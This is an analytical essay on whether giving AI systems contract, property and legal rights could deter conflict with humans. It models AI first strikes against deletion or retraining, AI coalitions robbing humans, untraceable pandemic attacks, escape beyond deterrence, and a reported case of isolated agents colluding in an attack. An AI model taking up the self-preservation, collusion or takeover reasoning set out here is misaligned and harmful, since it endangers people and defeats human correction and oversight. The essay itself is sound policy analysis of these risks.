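Property might also give humans and AI systems a reason to leave each other in peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model relations between humans and AI systems whose goals partly conflict with theirs. The systems can anticipate what humans will do, and are strong enough to have some chance in a conflict but not to be sure of winning. The model treats each side as a single player. Each can ignore the other or attack it, where attacking means trying to take away its power for good. For humans, that includes switching the systems off or retraining them. The payoffs, with the AI side's first, are:

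| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein think present law gives AI systems a reason to attack humans. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent. The law lets it delete the old system, and the police would help if the system resisted. The company gains from the replacement, while everyone bears the risk that the old system will retaliate. The old system can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first, and hard enough that humans can't hit back.

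The order of the payoffs matters, but their exact values don't. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first gives an advantage. They accept that relations between humans and AI could be a less dangerous game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI systems with penalties would not help, because they already expect destruction and, like a raider under permanent boycott, have nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. In one version, humans get 3,500 by exploiting the systems, and the systems get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting. But if a one-sided attack by humans brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement is possible. The systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to ignoring them, which adds up to more than 3,999.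 Humans would also always be tempted to withdraw a right that only costs them money.

### Peace through small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A contract to supply a vaccine in exchange for computing time is small enough for a court to handle, but a contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. In the vaccine deal, each side would do better by cheating if there were no court. A court removes that gain by making a party that takes delivery and refuses to pay hand over what it owes, plus some of the costs of the case. Both sides then keep the bargain, and each earns a payoff of 3 in the model.

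Each side earns only 3 per trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so trade is worth more than attack if both expect at least that many trades.

Property rights let AI systems keep what they earn, which gives courts something to take away. Salib and Goldstein would use the threat of losing rights to impose duties, for example by withdrawing a system's rights if it spent its wealth on becoming more dangerous to humans. They would not give systems a right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these could change the balance of power suddenly or hide the change.

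These rights do not guarantee peace, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is better than attacking only if the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. That limit rises to five in six if trade is worth 10,000, but falls to about one in a thousand if trade is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein accept that the two sides need a way to reassure each other, and think that granting the rights would help by signaling that humans meant to trade.

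There is some evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In an experiment in Israel, people who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. And none of this evidence involves a party that might soon be able to do without its trading partner.

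### When trade may not be enough

The count of 1,667 trades is calculated without discounting, so a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general mean only that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount factor is high enough. With a discount factor of δ per trade, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, their discount rate must be below about 24 per cent a year, which patient parties could easily meet. If they trade once a year, the limit is 0.06 per cent, and no number of trades is enough for parties who discount the future more than that.

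A large theft also becomes more tempting as trade makes both sides richer. In the model, a surprise attack always brings the attacker 5,000, but a real attacker could also seize whatever the other side had saved from years of trade. Salib and Goldstein answer that war destroys much of what the attacker hopes to gain, and that the attacker may lose. Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100, a war would destroy 20 of that value, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

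That calculation explains why the two sides might keep the peace, but the peace could still be unfair. If the AI side's chance of victory rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 from war and humans only 8. Both sides would still prefer to war a settlement that left humans with between 8 and 28.

Human labour may also lose its value to AI systems, leaving humans with little to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better at some tasks for longer than many expect, and that AI systems could gain by hiring people even after becoming better at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would lose her $500 of legal work, so she hires an accountant who is slower but charges $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines and save the chips for work it values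 more.

This reply depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. If AI systems are short of energy, they would rather do the maintenance themselves, and Salib and Goldstein accept that such systems would have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. The lawyer in the example also chooses only between hiring the accountant and doing without her, whereas a system that could safely rob people would weigh hiring them against robbing them.

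The model also assumes that nobody knows when the last trade will be. If both sides expected human labour to become worthless in 2060, they would have no reason to keep the peace at the last trade, therefore none at the trade before it, and so on back to the present. Cooperation breaks down this way in any repeated game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date would help, but the reason for peace would weaken as the date seemed closer.

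AI systems might also use their wealth to gain power over the courts. Salib and Goldstein concede that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts that enforce its contracts. They argue that AI systems would want to do so only if it were worth more than continued trade. That would require weapons so cheap, fast and precise that humans could neither resist nor destroy anything valuable first. This is a good answer to the danger of sudden attack, but a rich party can also capture a court slowly, by hiring the best lawyers and paying for the campaigns of friendly legislators. Their model leaves this out, because each side can only trade or try to destroy the other. Taking away the rights of systems that misuse their wealth would also depend on the same courts.

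### Making human promises believable

Humans can threaten and cheat AI systems too. Today an owner can promise a system a share of what it earns and then keep everything, or threaten to delete it unless it works harder. A customer can take its work and refuse to pay. The system can't sue either of them. A system that expects such treatment has less reason to cooperate and more reason to resist, whether or not it feels anything. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends only on how systems behave. If AI systems could suffer, there would be a separate moral reason to protect them.

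Abusing a few people can also damage trade for everyone else. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal around 1600, where the Inquisition imprisoned merchants of Jewish descent and took all their property. Foreigners who had lent money to a prisoner could not get it back, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

Individual humans and companies are already punishable because they have names and property, and they respond to fines. But AI systems have no one to impose those fines when they are the victims. The right to sue would let them ask a court to do so. They might also boycott an abusive customer. A thousand copies with a shared goal could sustain a boycott more easily than medieval merchants could, because no copy would gain by breaking it, but the same unity would make them dangerous if they turned to extortion.

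However, no court can easily punish humanity as a whole if voters decide to take the rights away. Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to last because humans would profit from them. They point out that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote in many elections, and of foreign companies, which have no right to free speech when they operate abroad. Few governments tax either group so heavily that its contract and property rights become worthless. But immigrants and foreign companies often have governments of their own that can retaliate, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Humans who expected AI systems to overtake them might also prefer to attack while humans were still stronger.

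Developers often test AI systems in invented situations, which gives the systems another reason for doubt. A system can't easily tell whether an offer is real. In 2025 the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that developers adopt a special string of characters and never lie to a model in a message that contains it. Developers could also build a record of keeping their word. In an experiment reported the same year, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus money to spend as it chose if it openly objected to its training, and they later spent the money as it had asked. The sums were small, but later models may learn from such reports that humans have kept such a promise.

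In November 2025, Anthropic made a broader commitment to preserve the weights of the models it had released. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they are needed to run a model again. One reason Anthropic gave was that some models had behaved dangerously in tests when they faced shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that the promise can reassure a system only if the weights are what its goals depend on. If the actor is a single conversation, or a group of agents with a shared memory, keeping the weights doesn't preserve it. Anthropic also has not promised to run the old models again, and a model could not sue the company for deleting its weights.

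## Would powerful AI systems help to protect humans?

Courts can protect people from AI systems only while somebody can enforce court judgments. If AI systems become much stronger than humans, other AI systems may be the only parties able to enforce them. Some writers hope that powerful AI systems would restrain one another, and that this would also protect humans.

Suppose six of the ten traders are groups of humans and four are AI systems, and one of the AI systems steals 4 from a human group. The thief gains only 0.1 a year from its trade with each human group, but 3 a year from its trade with each of the other three AI systems. Ignoring any delay, a boycott must last this long before the thief loses more than it stole:

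| Who boycotts the thief | Thief's loss per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six human groups | 0.6 | 7 |
| Six human groups and one AI system | 3.6 | 2 |
| Six human groups and two AI systems | 6.6 | 1 |
| Six human groups and three AI systems | 9.6 | 1 |

If the thief has a discount factor of 0.9 and the boycott starts a year after the theft, humans acting alone would have to boycott it for thirteen years instead of seven to deter it. With two AI systems on their side, one year is still enough. But the three AI systems could deter the thief without any humans, because their trade alone is worth 9 a year to it, so they need the humans' help far less than the humans need theirs.

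The hope that AI systems would give this help depends on six premises:

1. There will be several powerful AI systems with different aims.
2. They will keep the peace by joint punishment, not by merging or by one of them conquering the rest.
3. The rule they enforce will cover humans.
4. Others will notice attacks on humans and find out who was responsible.
5. The others will be able to hurt the attacker.
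6. They will be willing to bear the cost.

If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. If the argument failed, humans might still be safe for reasons other than joint punishment, for example because developers had built AI systems that cared about people.

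### One powerful system or several

Several companies now build AI systems of similar strength. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay written with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Nora Ammann notes that at least three companies take turns having the best model, and that others that publish their models openly keep catching up. She expects that, for at least the next few years, no single company, government or AI system will dominate the rest.

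This could change if AI systems began improving themselves very quickly. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi discusses a model that depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement brings the next one sooner, and slows down if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that r has recently been above 1. But researchers were also getting more chips and data during that time, whereas a sudden acceleration would have to rely on existing chips. He therefore puts the chance of such an acceleration at 5 to 10 per cent, a personal estimate based on data he calls extremely noisy.

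Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less confident that there will be several systems. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, they argue that one AI could make a breakthrough and use its head start to control the world. They consider this hard to predict, but think a plan that needs several competing systems starts at a disadvantage.

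Progress also doesn't have to be sudden for one system to win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on how many superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) to expect, model a leader that attacks its follower as soon as it can. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time the follower needs to prepare a defence, and L the follower's lag behind the leader. The attack succeeds if

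A < L + D.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, a follower is safe when it lags the leader by less than 20 days. A three-month lag would leave it exposed, even if both systems took years to develop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe someone who expects a lag of months but expects attacks and defences to take only days. The probabilities they assign to this person imply at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner.

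The leader in the model always attacks and never bargains, so the model may overstate the likelihood of conquest. A real leader might fear that its attack would fail or that governments would shut it down. Still, the formula shows that defenders need either a short lag or defences they can prepare much faster than an attacker can prepare an attack.

The systems also need different aims. Yudkowsky and Soares count a group of copies as a single AI if the copies all work toward the same end. So if three companies each ran a million copies of their own model, there might be only three independent parties to restrain one another, or fewer if similar training had given the models similar goals.

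### Alliances against humans and alliances with them

AI systems with different aims might still find it easier to divide up what humans own than to police one another. Suppose the four AI systems take 4 from each of the six human groups and share the 24 equally. Each system gains 6 at once but loses 0.6 a year if all trade with humans then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, that lost trade is worth 5.4, so each system comes out slightly ahead. If trade with each human group were still worth 1 a year to each system, as among the original traders, each system would lose trade worth 54 to gain 6.

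Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) that powerful parties often exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other. He thinks they can do this because they negotiate faster with each other than with the weak. In his example, a small tribe offers to help one of two rival colonial powers that have reached its land against the other. Before the tribe next meets its chosen ally, the two powers meet many times. They both work out the tribe's plan, the rival offers the ally a better deal, and they settle at the tribe's expense. Humans trying to play AI systems off against each other could be in the same position, because the systems might exchange thousands of proposals while people were reading the first.

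One of Ruthenis's readers objects that colonial powers mostly raced and fought one another, and that native peoples took sides in those wars. The reader suggests that some peoples, such as the Cherokee, fared better than others partly because of the allies they chose, but accepts that colonised peoples did not generally end up better off. This history is some evidence that strong parties with different aims will quarrel, but much less evidence that their quarrels protect the weak.

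AI systems might also avoid the need for punishment by merging. They could jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and give it their resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems might be able to check that such a deal was honest by inspecting one another's minds, while humans could not tell an honest design from a trick.

Assadi doubts that AI systems will find this so easy. Rational parties often fail to agree because each hides what it can do, or because neither can commit to keeping a promise. Sharing a model's weights does not by itself show what the model intends, and a jointly built successor could contain a flaw that one of its builders hid. These are good reasons to doubt that a merger would be quick or complete, but joint punishment also requires AI systems to trust one another somewhat. The second premise is therefore true only if AI systems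 can coordinate well enough to maintain a boycott but not well enough to act as a single agent. Human states have been somewhere in this range for centuries, which is some evidence that it isn't narrow, though AI systems could pass through it much faster.

Another of Ruthenis's readers suggests that engineers could keep AI systems from conspiring by having each one handle a single request and then forget it. This would make a conspiracy harder, but keeping AI systems apart has already failed at least once. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents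 said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the group.

This is much weaker evidence about rival systems. All the agents came from one developer, and many were trying to fool the same automated test, so a trick one found could help the rest. A system from one company would often lose when a competitor's system gained. Rival systems might also have learned to distrust each other, which agents with a shared goal had no need to do.

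Ammann expects alliances that include both humans and AI systems. People would have AI representatives that understood their interests and bargained for them as quickly as any other party could. The allies would check that others kept their agreements by using secure hardware and sensors that reveal tampering. They would spend part of their gains on defence and part on making membership more attractive. Having AI representatives would answer Ruthenis's point about speed, but only if they were loyal. Ruthenis assumes that nobody has found a way to ensure loyalty, while Ammann thinks existing training methods can produce powerful AI systems that are essentially aligned, meaning that their goals fit human interests. They therefore disagree about alliances largely because they disagree about whether developers can make AI systems trustworthy.

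How people treat AI systems could also affect who sides with whom in a conflict. Assadi notes that most ways of dividing the world into groups, even natural ones, do not lead to war, and he sees no reason for AI systems to unite against humans merely because they are all AI systems. But if the law denied all of them rights, they would share a grievance. He mentions Haiti, where in 1804 the leader of a successful slave revolt ordered the killing of the remaining French.

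### Property and the hen's eggs

Even if AI systems punish theft from one another, they may not care about theft from humans. Assadi thinks they would care, because robbing humans would make AI systems' own property less secure.

Assadi draws a comparison with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to take this wealth, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Some Americans would object out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the states hold back mainly because after such a seizure nobody could trust that their own property was safe. People would then invest less, so the other states would have less to buy with what they had taken.

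Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a solution that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. The law already defines who owns what, so AI systems could follow it without negotiating a new rule. If they decided to rob humans, they would first have to agree on who would lose protection, and each would then have to wonder whether it might be next. Salib and Goldstein's case for peace depends on AI systems wanting to buy human labour. Assadi's argument doesn't require humans to be strong or even useful, so it also covers people who do no work and live on income from their property.

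As evidence, Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were attacking nearly everyone's property, so the episode is weak evidence about what happens when owners rob one clearly marked group and leave each other alone.

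Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could consistently respect one another's property and not ours. Someone who sees a farmer take a hen's eggs does not conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours next. And if AI systems could inspect each other's minds, they would not need to judge a partner's honesty from how it treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws make mice its rulers and the owners of most of its property. We can expect the humans living there to take over before long, even though we can't say exactly when.

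People have treated other people in much the same way. In the 1830s the United States government forced the Cherokee off their land despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the wars against them became harder. He may be right, but settlers went on buying and selling land among themselves, and their own titles did not become worthless. He also cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who turned against the Nazis when they began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent. The Nazis did extend their persecution to more and more people, but most non-Jewish German business owners kept their firms, and many bought Jewish ones cheaply. These cases support the hen's-eggs reply, since the robbers limited whom they robbed, and other owners could rely on that limit for years or decades.

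Assadi's argument is stronger where robbers would struggle to draw such a line. He expects AI systems to be more likely to rob humans if a separate, very powerful society of them suddenly confronts human society, and less likely if many kinds of AI system develop gradually inside organisations that also include people. Amazon, for example, is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the same law applies to both and Amazon doesn't seize his ice cream.

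Debts could give AI systems a more direct reason to protect humans. Suppose the human group that loses 4 had borrowed 3 from another AI system. If the group can no longer repay, the lender loses 3, whether or not it fears that the thief will attack it next. Foreigners who lent to Portuguese merchants around 1600 had a similar interest in the Inquisition leaving those merchants alone. The thief could buy off the lender by repaying the 3, but that would reduce the thief's gain to 1. People who owe money to AI systems, or own companies together with them, may therefore be safer than people who only own land. This protects only as much of their property as the AI systems have a stake in.

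AI systems might also have reason to protect the weak because they may become weak themselves. Young people can support protection for the old partly because they expect to be old one day. Similarly, today's AI systems may be much weaker than those developers build ten years from now, and might want a rule against robbing weaker parties to be in place by then.

A rule against robbing others does not bind unless someone has the power to enforce it. A later AI system with nothing to fear from earlier ones would lose nothing by robbing them, even if they had kept the rule themselves. It would have a selfish reason to keep the rule only if it feared punishment, perhaps from a still stronger system that came after it. A system that knew it would be the last and strongest would have no such reason, and the rule would unravel back to the present, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known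 last round. Uncertainty about which system will be the last would preserve some of the incentive. Even then, today's AI systems could support a rule that protected parties as capable as themselves but excluded everyone weaker, including humans.

### Attacks that nobody can trace

An AI system that expects to steal without being identified has no reason to fear a boycott. But Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that most AI systems would do better by obeying the law if it let them own property and trade. His example is a system about as capable as a human that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may switch it off, which would stop it from making more. Crime is therefore a poor strategy if the system can earn money and buy paperclips openly, even though it doesn't care about people.

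One of Barnett's readers replies that this system would also compare the risks and benefits of crimes it could commit in secret. Suppose an AI system would double its wealth if a pandemic killed the people who were managing their side of a contract badly, and it had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If the penalty were to take away everything it owned, its expected wealth after releasing a disease would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it had before. More generally, if a successful attack multiplies the attacker's wealth by m, the chance of being caught has to be above

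1 − 1/m.

The required chance is 50 per cent for an attack that doubles the attacker's wealth and 90 per cent for one that multiplies it by ten. If the attacker also stood to lose future income, a lower chance would be enough.

Barnett cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational enemies can usually find a bargain that both prefer to a destructive war. Barnett's critic answers that here the bargain would be extortion. The AI system would demand money in return for not releasing the disease, and another system could demand more five minutes later. An attacker that relies on secrecy also can't make such a demand without giving itself away.

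The critic adds that most people never look for crimes they could get away with, because they care about fitting in with those around them. Laws therefore have to deter only a minority. An AI system without that motive might examine every opportunity for crime. If there were thousands of such systems, the law would have to deter nearly all of them, since a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

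Other AI systems could help humans watch for these attacks, and an attack with many steps leaves many traces. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus may need to order genetic material, hire a laboratory and buy equipment, and each supplier could keep a record. The secure hardware and sensors that Ammann proposes would make these records harder to forge. These measures would work best if AI systems could do little in the physical world without suppliers that others could inspect.

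Noticing an attack is easier than finding the attacker. Everyone would notice an engineered pandemic, but they might not be able to tell it from a natural one. An attacker could also plant evidence against a rival and so provoke a boycott of the wrong system. If the evidence were too technical for people to understand, they would have to rely on AI investigators, some of which might have gained from the attack or be allied with the attacker. Several investigators with conflicting interests would be more trustworthy than one, unless they were all content to let humans suffer.

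### Attackers beyond the reach of punishment

Even when everyone knows who the thief is, a boycott will fail if the thief can do without its partners. If it builds its own factories and gains only 0.3 a year from each of the other AI systems, a boycott by all nine takes only 1.5 a year from it and must last three years to outweigh the theft. If it needs nothing from anyone, the others must use force or give up.

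A superintelligence might also become impossible to deter by force. It could build factories underground or in space, where its rivals could not watch them, and use those to build more. It could then strike with a weapon that nobody else had thought of. Its rivals might have been able to deter it while it still depended on them, but they could not punish an attack that none of them survived. A system with copies in many hidden places might also accept retaliation that destroyed most of what it owned.

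Ammann proposes investing in defences early. Her examples include software proved to be secure, robots that are hard to tamper with, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and systems that detect new diseases early. Such defences deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed, so they can work even if nobody can identify or punish the attacker.

Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and costs 10 to prepare, so its expected profit is 80. If better defences reduce the chance of success to 20 per cent and raise the cost to 25, the attacker can expect to lose 5. Even a small penalty would then make the attack clearly unattractive, whereas without the defences a penalty would have to take more than 80 from the attacker on average to make the attack unprofitable.

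Defences can alarm others if they look like preparations for an attack. A reader of Ammann's essay, drawing on Eric Drexler's work, suggests that parties could reduce this fear by proving that what they built was purely defensive. They could then build as much defence as they needed, even if it took several units of defence to stop each unit of attack.

However, AI systems will not necessarily want the same defences as humans. Both gain from secure software, but AI systems cannot catch diseases. Humans may therefore have to pay for their own protection against biological attacks, which are among the attacks that threaten them most.

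Ammann also argues that fighting over the Earth would make little sense when space contains so much more matter and energy. One reader objects that algae spread into whatever water they can reach, including contested areas, even when there is open water elsewhere. An AI system that seeks as many resources as possible might likewise take both the Earth and space, unless the Earth was defended well enough to slow it down. And a system that went into space first could come back later, when it was stronger and no longer needed to trade with anyone.

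No reply deals with an attacker that is already far stronger than everyone else combined. Ammann accepts that her coalitions would fail against such an attacker, and that there may not be much anyone can do if attacking is much easier than defending. Her proposal is best understood as a way to prevent anyone from gaining such an advantage. It depends on defenders building protection faster than attackers can find ways around it, and nobody can establish this for weapons that don't yet exist.

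### Who would pay to protect humans

Each AI system that joins a year's boycott loses 3 in trade, assuming that the trade is worth the same to both sides. It will accept that loss out of self-interest only if it expects to save more later. Suppose one year's boycott would stop the thief for good, and that otherwise the thief would steal 4 from a given AI system each year with probability x. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping the thief is worth 4x × 9 = 36x to that system. Joining a boycott that needs its help is therefore worthwhile if

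36x > 3, or x > 1/12.

Assadi's argument works even if the risk to an AI system is only slightly more than 8 per cent a year. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, robbing humans is no sign that the thief will rob an AI system, and x could be close to zero. The sixth premise then fails along with the third. Even if all three AI systems felt threatened, a one-year boycott would need only two of them, and each would prefer to leave it to the other two.

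An AI system might also hesitate to join because doing so would draw attention to it. *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a blog post about artificial superintelligences, argues that if there were many of them, fear of being destroyed by the others could keep any one from seizing power. The same fear might lead each to hide and avoid gathering many resources. That would make conquest less likely, but a system in hiding could not deter attacks on humans by announcing that it would punish the attackers.

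Humans would be better off if some AI systems cared about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one aligned system is 27 per cent with three systems and 88 per cent with twenty. In the example, a two-year boycott by one aligned system and the six human groups could outweigh the gain from the theft. This is a good reason to prefer several systems to one, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humans might be caught in a war between them.

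The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. Developers learn from one another and use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect nearly every system. If there were a 90% chance that such a flaw made all twenty systems unfriendly, having twenty would be no safer than having one. Developers could reduce this risk by training systems in different ways, but those systems might then find it harder to understand one another's intentions.

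AI systems that don't care about humans might still protect them to improve their own reputation. Ammann mentions the idea that a system could show other AI systems that it is cooperative by caring for weaker parties, much as people can earn trust by punishing a selfish stranger. The signal would be useful only if AI systems that were kind to humans also tended to keep their word to other AI systems. Among humans, treatment of animals may not predict honesty in this way, since hen farmers are not known to be less honest than vegetarians.

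Humans could also pay for help. Two AI systems would lose 6 between them in a year's boycott, which the six human groups could repay by giving 1 each. If the thief would otherwise take 4 from one group or another every year, each group would save an average of 2/3 in every later year, worth 6 to each group at a discount factor of 0.9. Knowing this, the AI systems could agree among themselves to charge nearly 4 a year for protection, which would leave the humans hardly better off than if the thief had gone on stealing. To get a better price, the humans would need AI systems that competed to protect them, or property that AI systems could not simply take.
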